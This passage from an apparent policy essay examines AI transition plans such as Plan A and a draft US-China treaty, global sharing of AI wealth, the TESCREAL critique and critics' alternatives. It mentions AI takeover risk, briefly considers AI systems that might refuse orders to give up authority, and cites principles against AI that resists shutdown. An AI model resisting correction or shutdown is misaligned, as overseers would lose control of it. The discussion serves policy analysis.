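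The hosts receive money, jobs and a share in the new AI economy. Canada is one of the world's richest countries, so rich countries aren't simply exporting danger to poor ones. Each country qualifies because of its location, and an owner could destroy its chips remotely without firing a missile. But the agreement in the passage is between the United States and China, and the hosts appear only as recipients of compensation.

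Countries that host AI data centers have already been attacked. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready* (Balents, 2026) describes how Iranian drones struck Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, in retaliation for the American and Israeli campaign against Iran. Iran then published a list of dozens more targets, including facilities run by Microsoft and Google. Exposure to attack was not part of the plan when the Emirates and Bahrain invited the data centers, whereas Plan A chooses its hosts because an army could reach them.

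Mongolia lies between Russia and China and has spent decades trying to avoid this kind of role. In 1992 it declared itself free of nuclear weapons so that neither neighbor could use its territory against the other. It has only about 3.5 million people and very little electricity. Even if chips became ten times more efficient, running 1 percent of the computing power that Plan A allows America in 2032 would take roughly twice the power that all of Mongolia's power stations can produce today. Someone would have to build the extra capacity, and Mongolia now gets most of its power from coal.

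The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that countries hosting the AI build-out will shape who controls AI and what values it contains. France, which has its own AI companies, might have that influence. Mongolia seems unlikely to have it if American companies owned the chips, Chinese inspectors watched them and either the American or the Chinese government could end the arrangement. A planner could improve these terms without weakening the deterrent, for example by letting Mongolia's parliament vote on the sites and requiring both powers to pay for any damage.

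### Two vetoes in the draft treaty

Scher and colleagues are more precise about who decides. Their executive council starts with the United States and China, and both must agree to any new measure. Either can veto what the treaty's technical body proposes. The council may invite selected countries to join its debates and see sensitive information, but they don't vote. It can also add members, most likely powerful states or those with specific leverage over AI.

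The draft likens this council to the board of governors in the nuclear non-proliferation system, a comparison that makes the council look better than it is. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board has 35 member countries, including many developing ones, and it usually decides by majority. Countries that gave up nuclear weapons under the non-proliferation treaty also got a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would pursue disarmament. Scher and colleagues similarly mention preserving access to AI's benefits in their preamble, and elsewhere they suggest attracting members with security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. But the draft's articles on governance, training and chips don't guarantee any country a particular amount of either.

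In one way the draft is fairer than the nuclear treaty, because its two most powerful members accept the same ban on certain training runs as everyone else. But only those two members control permission for smaller runs. Anyone planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and either can refuse. An Indian university would need a Chinese official's signature to train a medium-sized model in Bangalore, while India's government would have no equivalent power over a project in Shanghai.

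The rule would do less harm than it might seem to the work that Segun and colleagues want. A team in Cape Town with 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips could run them for about a week without asking permission. In that time, it could train an existing model with 70 billion parameters on about 24 billion tokens, or pieces of words, which is more text than most African languages have online. So it could adapt existing models to Hausa or Zulu fairly freely, but would face inspection if it tried to build a much larger African model from scratch.

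Non-members would fare worse. The treaty would deny them any AI chips that could contribute to superintelligence if left unsupervised, and members could impose sanctions on countries that resisted. A small country would therefore be formally free to stay out but would find it hard to do so in practice. Scher and colleagues would encourage Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, to accept inspections and declare itself bound by the agreement without signing, as it already does with the non-proliferation treaty.

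Scher and colleagues defend the small council on practical grounds, arguing that a treaty is easier to adapt when fewer parties have to approve changes and that America and China lead in AI. According to the Carnegie Endowment, all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers combined appear to have less computing power than one Amazon and Anthropic site in Indiana, and Italy, South Korea and Australia have no major known concentration of AI chips.

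But the need for a worldwide treaty shows that other countries matter. Scher and colleagues estimate that if America and China alone stopped, the next competitor would catch up in a couple of years. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that mid-sized economies could probably produce frontier models within a few years by pooling their computing power, although keeping up would take significantly more investment. If that is right, Alexander is wrong that no other country can do much, and these countries could refuse to sign the treaty until they got a vote.

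That would help South Korea more than Chad. In *The Differentiated Global South*, Cai and Guan (2026) stress how much developing countries' positions differ, and they treat Pacific and Caribbean island states as a separate type. A seat for India wouldn't necessarily give Tuvalu a voice. Seats for regional bodies might work better. The African Union, which Segun and colleagues see as the continent's coordinator, already has a seat at the G20.

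Every country could also take part through the United Nations, which has set up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue. South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) says the many high-level AI events of recent years have helped marginalise developing countries' priorities, and proposes connecting the summits to these UN processes. It praises India's AI summit for showing that poorer countries' concerns can be central. However, summits lack the power to stop a training run, which the treaty's council would have.

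### A smaller dividend for everyone else

Plan A gives people outside America access to the AI systems and a dividend, though a smaller dividend than Americans get. According to a comment on the alignment community's main forum, the plan's only stated reason for the difference is plausibility.

The AI Futures Project calls Plan A "a recommendation, not a prediction", and the scenario assumes that America makes only good choices. America gives up its lead in AI, shares control of its chips with China, its main rival, and allows Chinese inspectors into its data centers. Given those assumptions, it would be odd to defend the way the plan shares money with other countries as a description of how power would probably work rather than an endorsement of it.

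The plans still have some reason to be cautious. The United States spent about 1 percent of its federal budget on foreign aid before cutting that sharply in 2025. A plan that sent most of the dividend abroad might lose the American voters it needs, and then nobody would get anything. Whether a recommendation should defer this much to national self-interest is a dispute about premises, which a closer reading of the supplements won't settle.

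By the numbers in *Introducing Plan A*, the gap could be narrower without costing Americans much. The dividend reaches $1.6 million a person in 2035. If the roughly 270 million American adults gave up a tenth of it, they would keep $1.44 million each, and the roughly 6 billion adults elsewhere would each get about $7,200, around five times what the data workers in Madagascar earned in a year.

Other countries could also raise money by selling their own permits for robots and computing power, so their share depends heavily on how many permits the deal allows them. *Plan A by AI 2040* predicts that these caps will be the hardest part to negotiate, because there is no obvious place to settle. A cap based on population would favor India and Nigeria, while one based on existing industry would favor rich countries. If every country's cap then grew at the same fourfold rate, a country that negotiated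 badly in the first year would be stuck with the same small share for as long as the deal lasted.

The inequality could last much longer in the plan's epilogue, which covers property in space. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects that permanent property rights would come to reflect today's distribution of wealth, as some people bought up others' galaxies. The losers would be rich by 2026 standards but stay an underclass forever. The post doesn't discuss countries, but people who need money now have the most reason to sell early, and most of them live in the global South. Decolonial scholars would recognise the pattern from treaties in which people sold land for far less than it was later worth.

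### Who would pay a global dividend?

Most proposals for sharing AI's wealth would share it only within one country. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* cites OpenAI's proposed wealth fund for Americans as an example. The project asked 1,041 people in 64 countries what to do with AI wealth.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* distinguishes three reasons governments and companies might share AI's benefits: to help poorer countries' economies grow, to support technological self-determination, and to serve the political interests of the states with the most advanced AI. The reason affects what a country receives. Cheap access to an American model might help Malawi's economy grow, but it wouldn't make Malawi more independent, because the company or the American government could withdraw it.

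The political motive also favours some countries over others. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, from the organisation where MacAskill and Moorhouse work, suggests that the United States could credibly commit to sharing benefits and respecting other countries' sovereignty, so that they feel less need to race. This is a sensible way to reduce the danger, and it shows that planners have thought about the rest of the world. But discouraging a race is a reason to share benefits with South Korea, not with Malawi, which isn't racing. Forethought would also consider building advanced AI through a multinational project, which might give more countries a say over the technology.

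ECFR's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026) asks the G7 to treat countries in the global South as active partners and give them a fairer chance to develop advanced technology themselves. This proposal comes closer to self-determination than a dividend does, because a country that can build and repair its own systems keeps that ability if the payments stop.

An opinion piece in the Ethiopian newspaper Addis Fortune (2025) makes a more definite funding proposal. A modest levy on the profits or computing use of the largest AI and cloud companies would pay for an International AI Dividend Fund to support the countries hardest hit by automation. At today's profits, the levy would raise little for each person. If those companies together made $500 billion a year, a 2 percent levy would raise $10 billion, less than $7 for each person in Africa. The fund would become important only if AI made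 the companies vastly richer, which is also when poorer countries would need it.

The fund's payment rule could also entirely miss the exclusion that Lechuga López and Lara fear, in which people never find a place in the AI economy. A country qualifies by losing jobs to automation, so Kenya might receive money if its data labelers were laid off. But a country whose farmers and street traders had always been left out would have few such losses to report.

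In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova argues for a global dividend system and for planning it now. Paying people directly would avoid having to prove which country had lost the most, and it would bypass governments that might keep the money. Mobile money already reaches many people without bank accounts. But someone would still have to collect the money from companies in the United States and China, and neither plan gives anyone outside those two countries the power to do so. Like Plan A's dividend holders, the recipients would be unable to strike, but unlike them, they also couldn't vote out the government that cut their payments.

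## Does it matter what the planners believe?

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres think much of the harm AI does to marginalised people begins with the beliefs of people trying to build human-level AI. In a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday, they traced these beliefs to the eugenics movement and grouped them under the acronym TESCREAL.

The paper came out a year before *AI 2027*, and it criticizes companies and donors, not transition plans. But some of the people it discusses are connected to the plans. William MacAskill, who later co-wrote *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, is a leading figure in two of the seven ideologies. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute that published Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

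### Seven ideologies and one ancestor

Gebru and Torres coined the acronym while Torres was editing a series on modern eugenics, according to the transcript of Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* The table draws on Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, which closely follows Gebru and Torres's paper.

| Ideology | What its followers believe | Leading figures |
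|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to improve their bodies and minds until they become "posthuman" | Julian Huxley, Nick Bostrom |
| Extropianism | Intelligence and order should expand without limit, with free markets leading the way | Max More |
| Singularitarianism | AI that improves itself will soon overtake people and change the world too fast for anyone to follow | Ray Kurzweil |
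| Cosmism | Posthumans and AI should spread through space and re-engineer the universe | Ben Goertzel |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and good reasoning shows how much AI matters | Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good | William MacAskill, Toby Ord |
| Longtermism | The far future matters enormously to what we should do now | Hilary Greaves, William MacAskill |

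Longtermism is the belief that the effects of our actions on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. In a stronger version, which Greaves and MacAskill set out in 2019, these effects outweigh nearly everything else. The reasoning is partly arithmetic. Bostrom estimated that the universe within our reach could support 10⁵⁸ digital people. If so, reducing the risk of extinction by even one part in 10³⁶ would be worth 10²² lives, over a trillion times the number of people alive today.

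*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) lists three kinds of evidence that Gebru and Torres used: the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting on who funded whom, and scholarship on the history of eugenics. Gebru and Torres begin with Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for improving the human stock by controlling who has children. California sterilised people it considered unfit from 1909 until 1979. The biologist Julian Huxley promoted the idea of transhumanism in 1957, two years before he became president of the British Eugenics Society.

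According to Gebru and Torres, a second wave of eugenics began around 1990, when genetic engineering seemed to let individuals choose improvements that would take effect within one generation. The Extropy Institute, the first organised group of modern transhumanists, dates from 1988. By 1996 some leading figures on the Extropian mailing list were ranking races by intelligence. Bostrom apologised in 2023 for a message he had sent to the list in the 1990s.

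Funding also links these ideas to today's AI companies. The investor Peter Thiel gave Yudkowsky's institute more than $1.6 million, and backed DeepMind after meeting its founders around a 2010 conference on the Singularity. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. Anthropic raised $704 million within a year of its founding, including $500 million from the cryptocurrency businesses of Sam Bankman-Fried, then a prominent effective altruist and later convicted of fraud.

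Gebru and Torres conclude that the pursuit of artificial general intelligence has inherited the eugenicists' values as well as their vocabulary. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page about their paper from Gebru's institute, DAIR, lists racism, ableism and sexism among the attitudes still widespread in the movement. As evidence, the paper cites offensive statements by prominent members, support for Charles Murray's work on race and IQ, and a preoccupation with IQ. One former effective altruist described an internal scoring system that deducted points from people with an average IQ.

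The funding history is well supported and helps explain why several of these companies exist, but it explains less about why they are racing now. Gebru and Torres accept that many people working on AI don't hold these beliefs. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres grants that profit drives Microsoft and Google but considers the ideologies just as important. That was easier to believe when donors were funding small laboratories than it is now that companies are using enormous data centers to compete for customers.

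The paper's best argument about safety doesn't depend on eugenics. Engineers test whether a product does its intended job, but there is no particular job to test when a system is meant to do everything. In 2022, Meta advertised its model Galactica as able to summarise academic papers, solve math problems and more. It withdrew the public demonstration after three days because users had got the model to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense. Gebru and Torres therefore want companies to build AI with well-defined uses.

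### How AI safety built a field of its own

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024), published in the same journal, focuses more on institutions than on ancestry. It describes how the alignment community decides what counts as knowledge. The researchers use qualitative methods to trace the origins of effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety as ideas. They then examine how the community develops these ideas and passes them on through career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

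A student might read about AI risk on a forum, and an adviser from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation founded by effective altruists, might suggest a training program. If the student then publishes on the same forum, a grantmaker might see the work and fund more of it. Even if everyone involved is honest and clever, the student may never have to persuade anyone who doubts the starting assumptions.

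Prizes can bring in doubters, but the funder keeps a good deal of control. In 2023 Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 for essays that might change its mind about AI. A sceptic could win, but only with an essay that addressed Open Philanthropy's questions and convinced its judges.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that AI safety researchers who built a separate field outside academia escaped its problems but perhaps gave up some of its strengths. Publishing quickly is an advantage, since a paper about AI in 2027 is of little use if peer review delays it until 2028. But a journal editor might have sent a paper on mass unemployment to a labor economist for review, and a forum has no editor to do that.

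Ahmed and colleagues show how a group can come to share priorities without anyone enforcing them. They chose not to examine other communities in depth, so their study can't show that AI safety is more closed than, say, academic economics or AI ethics, which has its own conferences, foundations and shared assumptions.

The group's priorities also affect what it means by "safety". In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) start from a simple definition of AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They find that people in the field often talk as if AI safety were about catastrophes from future systems. A researcher who thinks this way can leave a biased welfare program out of safety work without deciding that its victims don't matter.

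### Does the label explain anything?

In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Ozy Brennan, a writer sympathetic to effective altruism, finds the acronym helpful in one respect, because it groups people who share assumptions even though they disagree about AI. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks anyone who delays it is responsible for deaths. Brennan points out that both believe, for example, that human minds aren't unique and that our descendants should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose common belief in elections would be obvious to a medieval peasant.

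Brennan objects that Torres infers a single, dangerous ideology from these shared assumptions. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman, and others mainly fund malaria nets. In an earlier defense, *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, Avital Balwit also denies that transhumanism or expansion into space is an inherent part of longtermism.

In an FAQ published at about the same time as Brennan's article, Torres denied ever having claimed that everyone who identifies with one of the ideologies in the acronym is a TESCREAList, and excluded effective altruists who care only about poverty or animals. This makes the label fairer but less useful for judging a plan, because a critic would have to show what each author believes rather than infer it from the author's associations.

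Torres has a better answer to the point about disagreement. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares want an indefinite worldwide ban on frontier AI research. But Torres notes, as the magazine Arc reports, that they think a safe superintelligence would ultimately be desirable and may one day be possible, perhaps after people have re-engineered themselves to be more intelligent. On this reading, Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree more about how to reach superintelligence than about whether it is desirable.

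Even when planners share a long-term goal, how they pursue it matters a great deal to people alive now. If a ban lasted 50 years, most of today's adults would never live with a superintelligence, whatever Yudkowsky hopes for the distant future. A shared goal also doesn't explain why one person drafts a treaty and another funds a startup.

Brennan thinks the real dispute is about facts. Toby Ord, a philosopher and longtermist, puts the chance that climate change will cause human extinction at one in a thousand. Someone who took longtermism seriously and saw no larger danger would have to consider temporarily banning airplanes. Longtermists don't campaign for this because they think AI is a larger danger, and Torres would presumably not be persuaded by a longtermist who ranked climate change first.

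Brennan seems right about most of the practical disagreements but leaves too little room for values. Facts about a risk don't determine how much people should sacrifice to reduce it.

### What Galton's statistics show about origins

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging an idea true or false by where it came from. For example, while studying heredity, Galton developed regression, a statistical method for estimating how one quantity varies with another. ProPublica used a later form of regression to show that the program used in American courts to predict reoffending treated Black and white defendants differently. If ideas were discredited because they came from Galton, ProPublica's finding would be discredited too.

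Huxley's eugenics is likewise not evidence about whether AI can automate AI research or whether researchers can control the result. Other evidence, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, bears on those questions. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, makes the same kind of argument against Gebru and Torres. It traces their language about false paradises to religious and political writing of the early and middle twentieth century, but that origin would not make them wrong either.

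Origins can still be a reason to look more closely. If a bank wrote its lending rules when it refused Black customers, an auditor should check its loans to see whether the rules still exclude them. Similarly, the history of IQ testing is a good reason to check which abilities a definition of superintelligence rewards.

People easily slip into judging an argument by where it comes from. When Balwit defended longtermism, Torres pointed out in *A Harmful Idea* that Balwit worked at Bostrom's institute and was therefore defending her boss. But Torres also answered Balwit's essay passage by passage.

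A better form of the critique looks at what a plan leaves out rather than where the planners' beliefs came from. People who share beliefs tend to agree on which outcomes count as success and to seek advice from others who already agree. Their plan may be well argued and still omit things that almost anyone else would have noticed. Readers can check for such omissions in the plan's text without guessing at anyone's motives.

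### Which parts of Plan A need longtermism?

Under Plan A, the world would wait about ten years for superintelligence. Suppose someone cares only about people alive today and believes that a superintelligence in 2030 would immediately end all death. About 60 million people die each year, so the delay would lead to at most 600 million additional deaths. Extinction would kill more than eight billion people. Even on this extreme assumption about the benefits, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 7 percentage points.

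Kokotajlo told the New York Times in 2024 that he saw a 70 percent chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity, and he puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15 percent. If even half of the difference is extinction risk, the delay easily passes the test without counting any future people.

Longtermism would make a difference to someone who thought the danger was small. If the risk without a deal were 3 percent, removing it completely would save about 250 million of the people now alive, fewer than the 600 million who might die because of the delay. A longtermist would still want the delay for the sake of later generations. Many AI ethics scholars also consider the risk small, but they don't expect superintelligence to abolish death, so they would lose little by waiting.

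The deal's other main provisions don't need longtermism either. Chip inspections protect people alive today, in both China and the United States, from an arms race. The dividend, $12 trillion in its first year, goes to living adults, and a strict longtermist might consider that too much to spend on them. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander appeals to patriotism. He hopes Americans will be able to tell their children that the AI transition ranks with D-Day and the American Revolution among the country's finest hours.

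Handing some government powers to AI is a more complicated case. Giving aligned systems the final say over nuclear weapons could prevent a war or a coup, which everyone has reason to want. But it requires confidence that a machine can hold such a power more safely than people can. That belief is close to the singularitarian part of the bundle, and many people who fear nuclear war would reject it.

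The handover may also conflict with the plan's aim of reversibility. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which introduces an interview with Kokotajlo, says the decade of delay is meant for solving alignment, spreading power widely and keeping the whole process reversible. A system that can refuse an order to launch missiles might also be able to refuse an order to give up its authority, unless its designers leave someone able to overrule it, but a coup could then start with that person. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement raises a similar worry about the rule that companies must publish their research, which can't be made secret again.

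Longtermist thinking is easiest to see in the epilogue, where people own property in space. Space property has some connection to present concerns, because rival powers might fight over the Moon or the asteroids. But a planner worried about that could extend the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which forbids countries from claiming territory in space, and leave the rest to later generations. Assigning ownership of galaxies makes sense mainly to someone who thinks most of what will ever matter will happen in them.

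The epilogue also assumes that people will care about their property in space. Another comment on the announcement expresses doubt about how it treats those who take little interest in theirs. A planner who expects trillions of people to live in space would see a galaxy as the largest inheritance in history, but a retired bus driver might gladly sell one for a better apartment.

Deleting Plan A's epilogue would change nothing in the 2029 agreement. So Gebru and Torres's critique applies best to the epilogue, the part of the plan that matters least before 2040, and their general account of the ideologies would be a poor reason to reject the inspections or the delay. The critique applies more strongly to MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper, because its grand challenges include claims to resources in space.

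### Who wrote Plan A?

*AI 2040 Plan A thread* lists six authors for Plan A: Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. Four of them also wrote *AI 2027* with Alexander. Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, Greenblatt works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, and Larsen did research at the institute that later published the draft treaty.

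Richard Ngo criticised drafts of the plan, and Scher and colleagues prefer a halt, but they too treat superintelligence as the central problem. In the same thread, a reader struggles to see whom such scenarios are for, and remarks that politicians neither know nor care what an acausal trade is (a kind of bargain between parties who can't communicate but can predict each other's choices). The idea is little known outside the forums that Ahmed and colleagues describe.

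The stronger version of the critique predicts that a group of planners will leave out what its members seldom encounter, and this fits Plan A quite well. Plan A specifies how to destroy data centers if the deal collapses and how many robots each country may build. It gives much less detail on how Mongolia could refuse to host those data centers, or who would protect the miners supplying the metal. A labor negotiator reading a draft would probably soon have asked what happens when a union objects to the robot cap.

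None of this shows that the authors think workers or Mongolians are worth less. People write about what they know, and six dockworkers planning for superintelligence would probably have written excellent rules on layoffs and overlooked the secret training runs. A narrow circle of advisers is enough to explain the omissions, and it is much easier to demonstrate than ideas inherited from eugenics. It is also easier to fix, because the AI Futures Project can add reviewers without anyone changing their philosophy.

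### Who agreed to take the risk?

Torres has since argued, in Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (September 2026), that AI companies are imposing an enormous danger on people who never agreed to it. This argument doesn't depend on what anyone believes, although the essay still offers an account of beliefs. If a fertilizer company in Toronto announced that its new compound might explode and kill everyone in North America, the authorities would rush to stop it. But the heads of AI companies say similar things about their products and carry on.

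The argument relies on the companies' own estimates, so they can't easily dismiss it as alarmism. Torres overstates one of them, reporting that Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave a 25 percent chance that AI might kill everyone, when he said in 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". Even a much lower figure would be extraordinary for a private business. American nuclear regulators aim to keep the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000 a year, and most such accidents would kill few people or none.

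Torres is less convincing on what the public would decide. A 2026 Pew survey found that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and only 10 percent were more excited than concerned. Torres infers that voters would probably end the enterprise. Some would vote to, but many people who worry about a technology want it regulated rather than banned.

The demand can't be for unanimous consent, because eight billion people won't all agree. The fertilizer company wouldn't need every resident's signature, but it would need a permit from officials who could refuse. Stopping AI also affects people who haven't agreed to it, including patients who might die waiting for a cure. But failing to give someone a new treatment is different from exposing them to a new danger, and doctors need permission to expose a patient to danger even when they expect the treatment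 to help.

People who reject Torres's account of the ideologies can accept this argument, and so can people who take alignment seriously. A writer at Common Dreams accepts that AI systems can pursue goals in ways their makers never intended, but asks whom the systems should be aligned with, since one that perfectly obeyed a dictator would also be dangerous. The South African newspaper Daily Maverick quotes the technology critic Tristan Harris as saying that "basically six people are determining the future for eight billion people".

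Plan A would partly meet the objection, because American voters can remove a president who takes too many risks but can't remove Amodei. But Chinese voters have no such power over Xi Jinping, and people in most other countries would share Kokotajlo's 15 percent risk with little say in it.

The scenario's pause in the mid-2030s is an obvious time to ask for permission. Governments could use it to hold a vote on whether to build superintelligence at all.

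## What do the critics propose instead, and where do planners agree?

The critics have programs of their own, and governments have already made parts of some of them law. But most of these programs deal with today's companies, employers and researchers, so it takes some work to see what they would do if superintelligence arrived. Planners often complain that their critics object to everything and never offer a plan. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A, has made a milder complaint, that nobody has worked out a rival proposal in comparable depth.

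### Making companies prove that AI is safe

The AI Now Institute wants to reduce the power of the largest AI companies. Meredith Whittaker and the scholar Kate Crawford founded the New York research group in 2017. In 2023 it joined two campaign groups in publishing *Zero Trust AI Governance*. The three groups want regulators to enforce existing laws at once and lawmakers to ban some practices, such as predictive policing. Companies would have to prove that a system is not harmful, much as drug makers do, so the public would not have to prove that it is.

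The three groups would also limit cloud providers' ownership of AI services. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, so a startup competing with Anthropic or OpenAI may have to rent computing power from a company that owns part of its rival.

The rule about proof would matter most if superintelligence were close. Nobody can yet prove that a superintelligence would be safe, so a regulator applying the rule strictly would have to refuse every request to build one. The result would be close to the halt that Scher and colleagues want, but the rule would bind only the countries that adopted it and would not help find secret projects. The Hugging Face break-in showed that regulators would also have to check systems before companies used them internally.

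Separating AI companies from cloud providers could speed up the race or slow it down. An AI company without a rich owner would have less money for compute, but it might also face more competitors, and a larger number of companies is harder to stop.

AI Now doesn't offer any of this as preparation for superintelligence. Its 2025 report *Artificial Power* calls human-level AI "the argument to end all arguments", because the promise of a machine that will solve everything can excuse almost any demand a company makes today. That is a good reason to distrust the companies' promises. But it leaves open what AI Now would want a government to do if such a machine were built, so Larsen's complaint is fair on that question.

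### Rights at work

Unions have the most practical program, because much of it already exists in contracts and statutes. *How Major Labor Unions are Positioning on AI* (Mills Rodrigo, 2025) found broad agreement among American unions that workers should have a say in where and how employers use AI. Actors won contract terms in 2023 on consent and payment for digital copies of themselves. The Teamsters, who represent many truck drivers, twice helped get a bill through California's legislature that would have required a human driver aboard self-driving trucks, but Governor Newsom vetoed it both times.

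European law goes further in one industry. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to adopt a directive on platform work, which covers people such as couriers who get their jobs through an app. Under the directive, only a human can decide to close a courier's account, and the courier can demand written reasons and a review. The largest platforms must also pay for an expert to help workers' representatives examine the software.

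Such rights could survive the arrival of superintelligence as long as courts could enforce them. They would offer less protection if the human reviewer approved whatever the machine recommended. For example, a manager who had to review 300 account closures in an eight-hour day would have about a minute and a half for each. A law that keeps drivers in trucks also can't stop a company from losing control of a system in its own data center.

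Unions have mostly written about the AI that employers are buying now. In 2023 the Communications Workers of America said it would not accept that AI's effects are inevitable, which is at least a reason to care whether anyone builds superintelligence. A few unions have since taken a position on superintelligence.

### Who controls a people's data?

Indigenous organisations have gone furthest in building an alternative to what Couldry and Mejias call data colonialism. Canada's First Nations Information Governance Centre promotes the OCAP principles of ownership, control, access and possession. First Nations health researchers began developing them in 1998, after long experience of studies by outsiders. In the 1980s, for example, a geneticist took blood from 883 Nuu-chah-nulth people on Vancouver Island to study arthritis, then used it without their consent to research their ancestry.

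Under OCAP, a First Nation collectively owns information about its people, much as a person owns personal information. It decides who may study the data and can see the data wherever they are held. Possession means physically holding the data, which makes ownership, control and access easier to enforce. The Centre runs a national health survey on these terms.

Te Mana Raraunga, a Māori data sovereignty network founded in 2015, makes similar claims in New Zealand. One of its principles is that data have a *whakapapa*, or genealogy, so every dataset should carry a record of where it came from and why it was collected. Another is guardianship, which means that whoever holds data has duties toward the people the data describe.

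The Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media has applied these ideas to AI. It asked Māori speakers to record themselves reading aloud, collected more than 300 hours in ten days, and used the recordings to build speech recognition software. Its license allows others to use the data only for projects that benefit Māori. In 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, including 1,381 hours of Māori. Te Hiku objected that OpenAI had no right to those recordings.

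The Māori recordings made up about 0.2 percent of Whisper's training data. If Māori had been able to withhold them, the model would have been worse at their language and otherwise almost the same. Community control of data therefore can't do much to slow superintelligence. It could still greatly affect how a community lived with superintelligence, for instance whether its schools ran their own language software or rented it from an American company.

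OCAP and Te Mana Raraunga's principles don't address superintelligence and weren't meant to. But some Indigenous scholars do consider what people might owe advanced machines. In *Making Kin with the Machines* (2018), Jason Edward Lewis and three co-authors draw on Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota thought to ask whether AI could belong to a circle of relationships rather than be a tool or a slave. Their question is closer to MacAskill and Moorhouse's concern for digital minds than to the fear of losing control of AI.

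### How unions came to oppose superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable and strong public support. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

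The condition about public support partly answers Torres's objection that nobody agreed to the risk. But the statement doesn't specify who would measure that support, or whether people outside the United States would count.

In March 2026, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) repeated the same two conditions, this time with the support of organised labor. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA signed it, as did the Future of Life Institute and the campaign group Pause AI. Whittaker signed, and so did Malo Bourgon, who runs the institute that published the draft treaty. Both Effective Altruism Estonia and Globaïa, which published the guide to the TESCREAL ideologies, also signed.

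The teachers' union, which signed, had joined Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 in a $23 million program to train teachers in AI, so signing did not mean breaking with the AI companies.

The declaration has 33 principles, by the Future of Life Institute's count, which draw on both camps' concerns. They rule out AI that resists shutdown and AI monopolies, and they would let people delete their personal data from training sets. The preamble criticises "an influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity, and Torres has made a similar criticism for years. But none of the principles mentions discrimination, trade unions or data workers. That is a serious omission in a document meant to unite people who care about AI's effects on society, and it may have made it easier for conservative groups to sign.

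Cooperation has gone in the other direction too. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) reproduces a letter in which the signatories ask for a federal minimum of protection that states could exceed. The Future of Life Institute and Oxfam America added their names by 7 May, after the other 40 organisations had delivered it. The letter concerns workers' rights and doesn't mention extinction. Data & Society also signed, though in 2023 it had sided with the "Stochastic Parrots" authors against the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. Adding a name to a finished letter takes little effort, but the two organisations probably wouldn't have signed the same one in 2023.

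The Pro-Human Assembly took place in Washington on 15 September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, was due to appear with Senator Bernie Sanders and Bannon (Curi, 2026, *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI*). Labor leaders were also due to take part (Combs, 2026, *Bernie Sanders and former Trump adviser to join AI event in Washington*). Policymakers were urged at the event to ban systems "too powerful for humans to control", while Trump dismissed such fears as a hoax (Combs, 2026, *'Pro-human' or 'sick conspiracy'?*). Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the next day (Stan, 2026, *Hit the brakes*).

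### The bill to ban superintelligence

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. It would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence in the United States, and pause work on advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is running and has set rules. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the pause covers systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. This threshold is ten times the ceiling in Scher and colleagues' treaty and a tenth of the reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 order. After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.

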